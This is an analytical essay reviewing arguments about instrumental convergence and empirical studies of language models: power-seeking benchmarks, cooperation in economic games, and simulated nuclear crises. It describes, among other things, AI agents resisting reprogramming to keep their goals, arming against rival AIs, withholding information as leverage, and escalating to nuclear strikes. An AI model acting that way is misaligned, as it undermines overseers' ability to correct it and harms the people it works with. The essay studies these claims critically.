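The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could expect of a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He finds that even if her desires were chosen at random, Sia would tend to leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and keep more choices open for later. He does not find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources and self-improvement. He concludes that the tendencies he does find are at best weak support for the prediction that superintelligence will end in catastrophe.

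One reply is that resources usually give an agent more choices, since an agent with money can still decide not to spend it. That seems right when the agent gives up nothing to get them, but acquiring resources often closes off other choices because it takes time and may turn friends into enemies.

Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argued more broadly that the fear of AI disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support that fear.

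Invented numbers can show the gap between a weak version and a strong one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its goal by working with people. Seizing control would raise this to 99%, but a failed attempt would leave it with no chance. More power would help, so the weak version holds. But the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 91% chance of success (0.90 / 0.99). Greater ability makes seizing control easier, but it also makes it less necessary. If the agent becomes so good at ordinary work that cooperation succeeds 98% of the time, the required chance of success rises to about 99%.

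This calculation assumes a goal that the agent can finish. An agent that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible never finishes. If seizing control would let it compute a thousand times as many digits as cooperating would, and it cares about nothing else, even a 1% chance of success is enough to justify trying. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether trained systems will have open-ended goals like this and how they will treat risk, and the theorems don't answer either question.

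Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related difficulty. It argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account it considers supports the dangerous conclusion. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. A second computer might raise a sand-counting agent's chance of success from 99.990% to 99.991%. If any increase is enough, taking the computer promotes the agent's goal, but so small an increase is hardly a reason to steal it. Defenders could reply that the argument needs only expected value, which weighs the size of the gain against the drawbacks of pursuing it. They would then have to show that the gains are large for most goals.

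Two other objections concern particular items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is irrational in the relevant sense when it neglects the means to a goal it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. This seems convincing for an agent that simply stops caring about chess. It is less convincing for a robot that still cares about chess and knows that an engineer will reprogram it tomorrow, because allowing this would make it less likely to win next week's games.

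In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have much the same reasons to fear the more capable result as people have to fear powerful AI. If he is right, two items on the list conflict, because an agent that improves itself could put its present goals at risk. Greater intelligence could make an agent more cautious, because it would understand the danger better. The agent would have less reason for caution if it learned how to pass on its goals reliably.

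### Whether advanced AI would arm itself

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger apply the argument to weapons. They hold that an advanced AI would have a reason to acquire military means, physical or digital, to fight potential rivals or bargain with them from a stronger position. They think even a benevolent AI might become a dangerous military one in this way. They list nuclear attacks on rival AIs, blackmail and a war between two AIs among the possible results.

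The point about bargaining holds even if no war occurs. Suppose two AI systems both want the same 100 units of computing power, and a war would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 units from a war, so both gain by settling for an equal split of the 100. If only one of them arms, its chance of winning rises to 70%, and it can expect 56 units from a war and its rival 24. If they then settle and share equally the 20 units a war would have destroyed, the armed system gets 66 and its rival 34. If arming uses up 10 units, the results are as follows.

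| | Other stays unarmed | Other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 50, 50 | 34, 56 |
| Arm | 56, 34 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both systems arm and each ends up with 40 units instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had armed. The numbers in the table don't depend on what the systems want the computing power for, so the same reasoning covers a system that studies diseases and one that counts sand. But if arming uses up 20 units, a system that arms alone gets 46 rather than 50, and one that arms in response gets 30 rather than 34, so neither should arm. An advance in weapons design that halved the amount used could start an arms race between systems whose goals had not changed.

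Turchin and Denkenberger accept that the strength of this drive depends on the number of rivals and on the relative speed of an AI's "takeoff", the period in which its abilities rise rapidly. Judging from the table, it also seems to require that the systems want the same things badly enough to fight over them. Two systems that served the same goal would have much less to bargain about. The argument is also better at explaining why an AI would acquire weapons than why it would use them, since both sides in this example prefer a deal to a war.

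Turchin and Denkenberger expect the drive for power to merge with national defence, and argue that a superintelligence built for defence would take off faster but have distorted values. That could well happen, but it would not be evidence for instrumental convergence. A military system that seeks better weapons because its government told it to is following its objective, whereas convergence would explain why a system built for medical research sought them too.

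### Looking for the behaviour in language models

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark was an early attempt to measure power-seeking in language models. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) assembled 134 text adventure games and labelled scenes in which a player gains power, deceives people or harms them. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, although they could steer agents towards less harmful choices. However, the games' writers had decided what to reward, so an agent may have sought power only because the game rewarded it.

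The 2025 benchmark InstrumentalEval tests more directly for the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. It has been used to compare models trained in different ways, including OpenAI's o1. As is usual in such comparisons, the models also differ in many other respects, which makes the effect of training harder to isolate.

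In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided much of this problem by testing 16 versions of one model, saved over the course of its training. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate worked examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earned a reward when an automatic check confirmed its answer, for instance to a mathematics problem.

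Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues counted those that scored at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

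Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise and then a fall in instrumental reasoning, with better evidence for the fall. Of the 19 tasks that prompted instrumental reasoning after the imitation stage, 13 no longer did so in the final version, and only 3 other tasks had begun to. Alparslan and colleagues give two different p-values for this comparison, 0.015 and 0.009, but both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

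The rise is harder to attribute to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of it had already happened during preference training, and the rate at step 50 was the same 38.2%. The peak at step 200 is well above the 34.2% and 38.2% measured on either side of it. The scoring was also least reliable at step 200, where a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses, compared with 88% for the final version.

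The method might also have exaggerated the fall. Alparslan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or fragments of words, which is short for a reasoning model. If later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit may have cut off more of their responses before they reached an answer. A breakdown of the rate by response length would help to rule this out.

Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence against Bostrom's argument that survival is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future. A model rewarded for correctly answering one mathematics problem gains nothing from surviving or owning more computers, so this training does little to teach it to seek either. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the training narrowed the model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that the checks reward. Their benchmark also measures what a model writes about a described situation,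 and they caution that a positive score doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

The wording of the prompt also affects this behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* used the same benchmark on another family of models and found that a short instruction against the behaviour sharply reduced it. Such an instruction changes what a model is trying to do without changing its abilities.

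Alparslan and colleagues also give preliminary results for a version of OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters. Its rate of instrumental reasoning also fell during further training, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. At both stages, the rate was about 10.5 percentage points higher than the smaller model's, a difference of 8 tasks out of 76. With only two models, the apparent effect of size could easily be chance.

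## How reasoning and training change cooperation in language models

Alparslan and colleagues scored what a model wrote about a described situation. Researchers can measure cooperation more directly in an economic game, because a model's choice changes its own score and other players' scores. They can also run the same game with and without reasoning.

### Why calculation favours keeping the points

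*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them to a group project or keeps them. The project doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the four players, including any who gave nothing. A contribution of 100 points therefore becomes 200, of which the contributor gets back only 50.

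| Other players who contribute | Result of contributing | Result of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player that works through the table finds that keeping its points earns it 50 more than contributing in every row. Yet the four players get 200 each if they all contribute and only 100 each if they all keep their points. Keeping the points is the better choice only if the player counts just its own points in this round. A player that counted everyone's points equally would contribute, because each contribution adds 100 to the group's total.

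The arithmetic determines a choice only when there is an objective, and Li and Shirado did not specify one. In their instructions, they explained the rules, stated that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were all uncertain, and asked for a choice.

Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. They then used chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and it was 33% with 15 steps. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect and answer again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%.

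Only the prompting changed, so this is good evidence that prompted reasoning reduced cooperation, though it is less clear how. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed cooperation and defection, compared the results, and finished by accounting for uncertainty and maximising its self-interest. That last goal was not in the instructions, so writing out the steps may have changed the model's objective as well as how it evaluated the payoffs. Textbook analyses of this game usually assume selfish players, and a model that starts writing one may adopt that assumption.

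### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning from five model families, with 100 trials per game. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each and choose whether to give them to the other, who receives double.

| Without → with reasoning | Points given (dictator game) | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
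|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Cooperation falls with reasoning in every comparison, although DeepSeek's drop in the prisoner's dilemma is too small to rule out chance. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, but the Claude and Qwen rows each compare one model with its thinking mode off and on. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning on that mode eliminated Qwen's cooperation but barely reduced Claude's.

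"Selfish" is also a poor description of some of these models. o1 gave away 42 points on average in the dictator game and gave nothing in only 16% of trials, whereas a selfish player would always give nothing because the partner can't give anything back. Yet o1 refused to cooperate in 84% of prisoner's dilemmas. One explanation is that it dislikes unequal results or doubts that its partner will cooperate. Such a model could share with a partner who has nothing, but defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates alone ends with 0 while the partner ends with 300.

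Three further games let a model give up points to punish someone. In one, a second player takes points from a third, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, which fits the idea that reasoning makes a model keep what it has. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit that idea, because it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game but punished the taker in all 100 trials, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. Claude also punished the taker slightly more often with thinking on. But when the models were the victims, all five punished less with reasoning than without it.

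The order of the options may have exaggerated some of these differences. In Li and Shirado's prompts, cooperating or punishing was always Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across the four games with these options, perhaps partly because it came first. Li and Shirado acknowledge this possible bias and recommend randomising the order. Option order can't explain all the differences, because models answered the dictator game with a number, and reasoning still reduced giving in all five model families.

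### Groups that play for ten rounds

A model that keeps its points in a public goods game might be playing well. To test this, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 agents into groups of four, using every combination of the two models, and had each group play the game for ten rounds. After each round, the agents learned what the others had done.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These totals appear to exclude the 100 points that each player received every round. If so, the most a group could earn was 4,000 points, 100 for each of 40 possible contributions. The GPT-4o groups achieved about 98% of that gain and the o1 groups less than a fifth.

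In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners in the early rounds by keeping its points while they contributed. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less, and o1 contributed a little more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. An o1 agent could therefore earn more than the GPT-4o agents in its group but far less than a GPT-4o agent in a group without o1.

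Better strategic reasoning might have helped the o1 groups. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of ending cooperation for good can make contributing worthwhile. Here, contributing earns 200 per round, while stopping earns 250 once and 100 per round afterwards, so contributing is at least as good if an agent values the next round at least one third as much as the current one. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play, so o1's low contributions look more like a failure to consider later rounds than like superior play.

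### Adding punishments and rewards

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the group's members. Members of one group also received 20 extra tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A reward gave another member 1 token, and a punishment removed 3.

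If all seven agents join the group with punishments and contribute everything, each earns 1.6 × 140 / 7 = 32 tokens from the project. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute gets 20 + 1.6 × 120 / 7, or about 47.4, which is 15.4 more. But if each of the others spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18 tokens and ends up with less than if it had contributed. An agent that thinks one stage further ahead should therefore contribute, provided it expects the others to punish. The others may not punish, because doing so uses up their own tokens and because the agents received new identifiers every round, so none could build a reputation as a punisher.

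| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, shown in the last five rows, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. But across its three settings, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. This evidence is only suggestive, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the high setting and one run of o1-preview. The extra contributions also did little to help o3-mini's agents, which earned 37 tokens per round at the high setting, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, punished or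 rewarded.

The reasoning models failed to cooperate in different ways. o1-mini's contributions declined to zero, and it chose the group without punishments 72% of the time. One explanation it generated was that, without enforcement, it would earn the most by contributing nothing, which is correct for a single round. At its lower settings, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, rather than calculating what would earn it the most. At its high setting, it swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

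Llama's generosity may be partly due to a mistake. Its stated reason for one contribution of 20 tokens was that a larger project would give it a larger payoff. In a full group of seven, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so this reasoning is wrong unless the contribution also attracts rewards. Llama did mention possible rewards, and enough of them could have made contributing worthwhile. Still, a model that overlooks a profitable defection will look cooperative, and improving its arithmetic could make it less cooperative even if its objective stayed the same.

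Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave their agents no goal, so each model had to decide what counted as doing well. The reasoning models all come from OpenAI, while the ordinary models come from three developers, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of one company's training.

### When helping costs nothing

Self-interest can explain why a model refuses to contribute in a public goods game, but not why it refuses to help when helping is free. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in the second situation. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had two tasks at a time, each of which needed four pieces. An agent could ask any holder for a piece, and the holder kept its own copy after sending it. Requests and replies were free and unlimited. Unlike in the public goods experiments,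 the instructions gave the agents an objective, which was to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and its more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between performance and capability was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

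This does not show that capability is irrelevant. With eight models, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Yadav and colleagues also measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and those votes may be a poor measure of how well a model manages requests among ten agents.

The more useful experiment automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all requests automatically, a model only had to share information and submit tasks, so a low score suggested poor cooperation. A low score suggested poor competence when the system instead answered all requests automatically, because the model then only had to ask for information and submit tasks.

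| Model | Normal | Requests automated (tests cooperation) | Replies automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal game, for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but managed its own requests poorly, while o3 completed nearly everything once others' help was guaranteed. Judged only by their normal scores, the two might have seemed equally uncooperative.

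The case against o3 is convincing because its written reasoning supports it. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's private notes, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information a bargaining chip, even though it lost nothing by giving the information away and so had no reason to bargain. o3 mistakenly treated the game as a negotiation, and being better at negotiating would not have corrected that mistake.

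The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In the normal game, it answered about 95% of requests, so it withheld little. Its score then fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests for it, although perfect requests should have helped a willing partner. The many automatic messages may have changed its behaviour or overwhelmed it, in which case the column labelled cooperation also measures the effect of those messages.

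Yadav and colleagues increased o3's output in two ways without using a more capable model. Paying agents $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared nearly tripled output. An agent that cares only about its own revenue is indifferent to sharing when it earns nothing, so any bonus gives it a reason to share. But output also rose by 83% when the instructions told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks.

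### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The studies so far use different games and together cover about two dozen models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. The games included auctions, bargaining and the stag hunt. Affonso used ten others to measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games.

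The models differed much more in how often they cooperated than in coordination or strategic depth. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares the models by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, so a low value means the models were similar. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which he measured with games that reward thinking several steps ahead. The cooperation rates he lists give a coefficient of about 0.5.

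Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions gave the number. Selfish players who all relied on backward induction would therefore never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Even selfish players who rejected backward induction would have no reason to cooperate in the last round, because nobody could retaliate afterward.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
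| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round nine, but in round ten, the last, Gemini stopped cooperating completely while Opus continued. In studies that Affonso cites, people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round. He suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, whereas Gemini 3 Pro cooperates while defecting could hurt it in later rounds. He also accepts that Opus 4.6 may not be applying backward induction. A reminder in the prompt that nobody can retaliate after round ten would help to distinguish these explanations.

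Either way, an average cooperation rate does not show the difference. A partner that knew only that Gemini 3 Pro cooperates 56% of the time would not expect it to always defect in the last round.

### How much the developer predicts

Affonso concludes that cooperation rates vary more with a model's developer than with its size, reasoning ability or generation. He supports this with averages and ranges for each developer, but does not calculate how the four factors compare.

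In a rough check using the rates he lists, grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among them. However, three of the developers have only one model each, which the grouping fits perfectly, and randomly assigning the models to groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. Separating his nine frontier models from the 16 others, which are mostly cheaper, accounts for about 36%, compared with about 4% for a random division of the same kind. On these figures, size or something that accompanies it predicts cooperation at least as well as the developer does.

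The frontier models also had different opponents, however. They played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The cheaper models also played against one another and themselves. Many models reciprocate, so how often they cooperate depends partly on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rates were 68.5% and 5.1%.

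Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated about 72% of the time, and Haiku 4.5's about 50%. These rates imply that if both models had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 37%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 32. This adjustment may correct too much, since some opponents probably cooperated more because Opus 4.6 did, but part of the apparent effect of size could well come from the choice of opponents.

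Some comparisons avoid this problem. GPT-4.1 Mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano faced the same range of opponents, and Mini cooperated more, at a rate of 38.5% compared with 15.1% for Nano. GPT-5 Mini also cooperated more than GPT-5 Nano, at 6.3% compared with 1.5%. Within these two generations, the more capable model was more cooperative, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models were simply more selfish.

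The nine frontier models also all faced the same set of strategies, and their cooperation rates seem to depend on the developer. The four Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and the five from OpenAI and Google between 23.0% and 56.2%. If the developer made no difference, the four Anthropic models would have had a 1 in 126 chance of taking the top four places. Affonso ran one trial for each combination of game and opponent with these models, so the individual rates are imprecise, but the gap between the two groups is wider than the margins of error.

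Knowing that a model comes from OpenAI or Google is much less informative. Across all sizes, OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso found the same imbalance when he compared the wording of the models' explanations. Models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer, but the ratio dropped to 1.0 without Anthropic. The developer effect in his data therefore comes largely from Anthropic's models.

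### Cooperation changes between versions

Affonso reports opposite trends at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The fall at OpenAI partly reflects a change in model size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. But cooperation still fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%. The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas it had been rising among the Flash models. The two trends therefore describe each company's small models and are a poor basis for predicting how its next flagship will behave.

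An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros shows how quickly such descriptions can go out of date. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), they ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile populations as a result. Anthropic's were the most willing to forgive.

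The older small models in Affonso's data show the same contrast between Google and OpenAI, but it had reversed by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Someone who had learned in 2025 that OpenAI's models were trusting and Google's were ruthless would have been wrong about both of these later models, even though each company's models had become more capable.

The tournaments also make it harder to call cooperation a success or a failure of reasoning, because a cooperative model prospers among reciprocators but dies out among defectors. A very capable model would have to work out which population it was in, and could then cooperate in one tournament and defect in another.

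### Separating ability, reasoning and training

Affonso's data include three pairs that differ mainly in reasoning, and the pattern from Li and Shirado's experiments almost disappears in them. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

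One likely reason is that Affonso's ordinary models also wrote out explanations while deciding, so they also did some reasoning. In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o answered in under two seconds on average. The large effect may come from working through the payoffs at all instead of answering at once, with longer reasoning adding little. That would fit how GPT-4o's cooperation dropped within the first few reasoning steps and then changed little. Repeated play is another possible reason, since a model that considers ten rounds and a partner's past moves can find selfish reasons to cooperate that a single round doesn't offer.

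Reasoning therefore has a demonstrated causal effect on cooperation in short games with no stated objective, ranging from almost nothing to the loss of all cooperation. Ability explains why a model can find the profitable defection, but not why models with similar scores for coordination and strategic depth act so differently. Within some families, the larger models also cooperate more. The behaviour of o3 in the game where helping was free is not evidence of selfish calculation either, because o3 had nothing to gain by withholding help.

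Training is the most plausible source of the remaining differences, mainly because few other explanations remain. Developers differ in their data, their methods for rewarding good answers, the sizes of their models and much else, so comparing their models cannot isolate one cause. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's practice of training models against a written set of principles makes them more consistent, but acknowledges that his observations cannot establish this. A direct test would train several copies of one base model with different feedback about cooperation, check that they score equally well on strategic problems, and then have each copy play the same opponents with reasoning on and off.

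## How the same models behave in different simulated nuclear crises

Changing the situation a model faces is cheaper than retraining copies of it. It also tests whether ability determines behaviour, because the model's ability stays the same. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in games with and without a deadline.

### Payne's crisis game

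OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The games involve two fictional states, one with better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other with a much larger army and a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable. The crisis has a different cause in each of seven scenarios, such as a contest over mineral deposits or a test of alliances.

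In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, publicly announces what it intends to do, and privately chooses an action, which can differ from the announcement. Both sides move at the same time, so neither sees the other's announcement before it acts.

Models choose their actions from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They see only a verbal description of each option, not the value between −95 and 1,000 that the simulation assigns to it. The side that takes the higher-valued action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap in values is wider. A large enough lead wins the game outright.

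Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident, which moves the action one to three rungs up the ladder. Only the side that has the accident knows the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident.

### The same models with and without a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory won. The win rates below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

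| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, open-ended | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Wins, deadline | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Average action value, open-ended | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action value, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour and results both changed when games had a deadline. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) in deadline games. It reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of open-ended games and all deadline games.

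Claude's behaviour hardly changed when there was a deadline, with a median peak of about 850 in both conditions, but its results were much worse. It beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline, mainly because GPT-5.2 fought back when there was one. As in Diplomacy, a player's results depend heavily on how the others play.

In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back against Gemini for 18 turns. On turn 19 of 20, it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had announced that turn, but Gemini could not have seen the announcement in time, so Gemini's surprise is not evidence that GPT-5.2 had planned to deceive it. Payne nevertheless describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint.

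In one other game, GPT-5.2 chose the final warning and again reached all-out nuclear war by accident. Claude never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and Gemini did so once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

### Why a deadline can change the best move

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 and losing 0. A player who is behind can launch a tactical strike that wins half the time but brings retaliation worth −30, so the strike is worth 50 − 30 = 20. With many turns left, the player may still have a 40% chance of recovering and winning by conventional means, so waiting is worth 40 and is the better choice. On the last turn, there is no time to recover, so waiting is worth 0 and the strike is better. GPT-5.2 made a similar point when it was behind on the last turn of the contest over minerals,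 writing that "there is no future turn to recover".

The player in this example has the same ability and objective throughout. GPT-5.2's ability was also the same in both sets of games, so nobody could have predicted both patterns from that alone. This counts against the claim that capability determines behaviour, but not against the weaker claim that it influences behaviour. Working out what the deadline meant also required some ability from GPT-5.2.

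Payne instead suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate unless it faced certain defeat. He points out that it kept holding back in open-ended games even while losing, and that it still tried to spare cities when it did strike. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that he can't prove it without access to OpenAI's training.

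The situation alone doesn't determine behaviour either. In the alliance scenario, which had no deadline, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

The 21 games provide only limited evidence for the deadline effect. All six of GPT-5.2's wins against other models came in deadline games, which would happen about 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against those models. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline and open-ended games also differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the strongest player in the open-ended games, in three of its four open-ended games and three of its eight deadline games.

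More seriously, no scenario appears in both sets. The open-ended games used the alliance scenario and two about rising and declining powers. The deadline games used four others, and the wording of some came close to recommending nuclear weapons. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" because their regime faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. Those rounds would be a better comparison, but he gives no results for them, and his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

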